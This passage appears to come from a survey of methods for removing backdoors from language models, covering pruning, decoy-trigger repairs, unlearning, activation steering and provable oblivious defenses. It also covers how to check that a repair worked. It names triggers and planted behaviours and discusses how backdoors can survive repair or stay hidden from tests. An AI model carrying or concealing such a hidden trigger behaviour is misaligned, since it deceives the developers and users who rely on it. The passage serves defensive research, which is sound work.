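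Pruning removes parts of a network. It could remove a backdoor without much harm to general abilities if the backdoor depended on a small part of the model and those abilities were spread over the rest. Hughes and colleagues tested this idea on the *ToxScreen* models with five pruning methods, and measured general ability with the multiple-choice test MMLU.

For backdoors that stop a model from refusing requests, removing half of the attention heads lowered the backdoors' average activation rate from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, lowered it to about 7%. In both cases the models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score. Removing half of all individual weights lowered the rate to about 2%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

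The backdoors that make a model write negative text were no easier to prune away than its general abilities. Removing half of the heads or layers reduced their activation rate from 46% to about 26% and MMLU accuracy from 58% to about 44%. With 90% removed, accuracy fell to chance, while the activation rate rose to between 61% and 81%. A model that badly damaged may write text that an automated judge scores as negative, so the rise isn't good evidence that the backdoor got stronger. Still, a developer can't count on heavier pruning to remove the backdoor.

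### Planting something known to remove something unknown

Lin and colleagues propose a more inventive repair called Locphylax. It requires the weights and some clean examples, but no knowledge of the attacker's trigger or the hidden behavior. It has three steps:

- Train the suspect model to give a fixed harmless reply, "What can I say", whenever it sees one of two made-up triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi".
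- During that training, push the last layer's activations for the two triggers closer together.
- Train the model to give normal answers when the made-up triggers appear.

The idea is that the new backdoors take over the old one, so removing the new ones also removes the old one. In a Qwen model with the attacker's trigger "Current year 2024", the last-layer representations of prompts containing that trigger ended up close to those of prompts containing the new triggers. The old and new backdoors also seemed to use the same parts of the model. Disabling one attention head in the most important layer reduced the old backdoor's activation rate by about 40% on average before the new backdoors were added, and by about 94% afterwards.

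Lin and colleagues report an average activation rate of 4.41% after the full repair, with individual results from 0% to 9.2%. They also tested a backdoor that makes the model refuse at first and give the harmful answer only later. The repaired models gave no harmful answers, but each was tested on only 26 examples, so the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use harmless facts instead of made-up backdoors. They train the suspect model on science questions, then make it unlearn them by turning its last-layer activations for those questions in the opposite direction. If h₀ is the activation vector before the unlearning and h is the current one, the loss is

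1 − cos(h, −h₀),

plus the usual loss on ordinary examples. They claim that this removes the backdoor along with the science questions, leaving an activation rate of about 1%. In their own test of Locphylax, the rate was between 13% and 27%, several times higher than Lin and colleagues reported.

Part of this gap may come from the backdoors, since Rachapudi and colleagues used triggers such as typos and repeated words. But their evidence also has problems. The text describes Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion parameters, but the main results list versions with 8 billion and 7 billion. The paper also gives activation rates and accuracies for unrepaired models with three types of trigger. These six figures match, to two decimal places, the averages that Lin and colleagues report for three different models, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Finally, Rachapudi and colleagues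 say their method doesn't rely on a clean model, but the detection step that decides whether to apply it compares the suspect model with a clean one.

The preferred version of the repair in *BackFlush* leaves a model's watermark intact, which Rachapudi and colleagues present as an advantage. A watermark is a signature that a model's owner puts into the model to prove ownership, and they say it works by the same mechanism as a backdoor, with a trigger and a planted response. If so, the repair leaves at least one kind of planted conditional behavior in place. An attacker might be able to plant a backdoor in the same way, and a developer without its trigger wouldn't know that it had survived.

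*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, describes two related methods. In one, researchers train several copies of the suspect model on different made-up triggers, look for components that the new backdoors share, suppress them, and fine-tune the model lightly to restore its performance. The other directs any backdoor into a separate block of the network during training, which the developer switches off before release. In most tests, this reduced the activation rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. It can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model, because it requires control of training.

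### Steering away from the behavior

Subtracting a vector from a model's activations might suppress a hidden behavior, if adding one can bring it out. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind "abliterated" models, which somebody has modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have this word in their names. Removing refusals changes a model's weights, so a backdoor added at the same time would be hard to notice.

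Harabor and colleagues built one steering direction from the six questions in Anthropic's work on defection probes. It did no better than random directions, and no single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but they point out that a user wouldn't know the trigger in practice.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern. Steering against a defection-probe direction reduced the activation rate by 44% for a jailbreaking backdoor, 38% for one triggered by a country's name, and 15% for one that made the model write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". It reduced the rate by at most 4% for the other three. They also built a direction from the trigger of one known backdoor and applied it to the others. This worked better on refusals, with a 77% reduction, but had almost no effect on the two sentiment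 backdoors.

Steering with individual features from a sparse autoencoder could be much more effective. Suppressing one feature reduced a sentiment backdoor's activation rate by 96%, but reduced the refusal backdoor's rate by only 44%. Suppressing another eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. So a developer would need triggering prompts to learn which feature to suppress. Mahmoud and colleagues regard steering mainly as a way to study causes, and they use the same features in a training method that keeps backdoors from forming.

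*Ghost Hunt* also warns that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, and the same could be true of other repairs. Lin and colleagues found that Locphylax slightly improved general ability, but they measured this with MMLU, which is multiple-choice. A developer would also want to read some of the repaired model's longer answers.

### Cured or merely quiet

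Researchers know how well these repairs work because they planted the backdoors and can test the repaired models with the triggers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. Ordinary tests can't show whether the repair removed the backdoor, because a well-made backdoor doesn't visibly change the model's responses to ordinary prompts even before the repair.

A developer who knows the trigger can test a repair simply by running the model on prompts that contain it. If the behavior appeared on 97% of such prompts before the repair and on none of 300 afterwards, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate on such prompts is now below 1%.

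Without the trigger, the developer can judge a repair only by the method's record with other backdoors. In the previous section's example, the probability q that a flagged model has a backdoor was 9%. If the repair removes nine out of ten backdoors, q falls to about 1%, but if it removes only half, q is still almost 5%. To choose between these figures, the developer has to decide which published backdoors most resemble one that nobody has seen, and the conflicting results for Locphylax suggest that this choice can make a big difference.

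A developer could improve on this guess with a test backdoor. One team puts a backdoor with a known trigger into a copy of the suspect model, and a second team, which doesn't know the trigger, carries out the repair. If the test backdoor survives, the repair is too weak, and if it disappears, the repair works on this kind of backdoor in this model. But the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove than the developer's, or have a different kind of trigger.

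The developer can also rerun the detector that flagged the model. For example, if a scan recovered a fixed hidden output before the repair and finds no trace of it afterwards, the repair probably helped. This is weaker evidence than a test with the trigger, because fine-tuning may weaken the sign that the detector measures without removing the backdoor. A partial repair could leave a backdoor much like a lightly trained one, which still works but is harder to detect.

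A model that passes a test with the trigger may still be able to produce the behavior. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some seemed to work through mechanisms resembling backdoors. The study concerns ordinary knowledge, but targeted unlearning of a planted behavior could fail in the same way. The model might learn to suppress the bad answer in response to the recovered trigger but still give that answer in response to another trigger.

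For these reasons, the trigger is often more useful for checking a repair than for making it. A developer who has the trigger might reasonably choose a repair that doesn't use it, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint, and keep the trigger only for testing. This also avoids training the model on the string later used to test it.

### When a proof can replace the test

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, in some restricted settings, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it or finding its trigger. This is an exception to the argument from verification, which depends on testing being the only way to find out whether a repair worked.

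A simple example shows the principle. Suppose the correct answer f(x) for a string of bits x is whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd or even. The defender doesn't know the positions but does know that the rule has this form. If r is another string of bits and ⊕ means adding two strings bit by bit without carrying, then

f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r).

The defender has a model g that answers correctly on all but a fraction ε of inputs, and the trigger is among the exceptions. To get the answer for an input x, the defender picks r at random, queries g on x ⊕ r and on r, and combines the two answers. Each query is uniformly random on its own, even if x is the trigger, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 2ε. If ε is 1%, the combined answer is right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 random choices of r is wrong less than once in ten million.

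The attacker can put any trigger into x, but the model almost never receives it, so the defender doesn't have to test whether the backdoor is gone. The defender does need to know that the model is right on most random inputs, which ordinary testing can establish. A rarer trigger helps the defender here by making ε smaller, and it also helps the defender in the game that Christiano and colleagues study.

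Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results of this kind for several classes of problem, using methods that don't require the model's weights. If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can correct the model's answers one input at a time. If they are close to a function that depends mainly on a few simple patterns in the input, the defender can build a new model without the backdoor.

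The guarantee depends on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model or the attacker. It doesn't extend to a model that writes code or gives advice, because nobody knows a rule for combining its answers to two random prompts into the correct answer to a third. An operator could do something loosely similar by rewording every prompt before the model receives it, which might destroy an undiscovered trigger string. But this method has no proven guarantee, and a trigger such as a topic or a date would usually survive the rewording.
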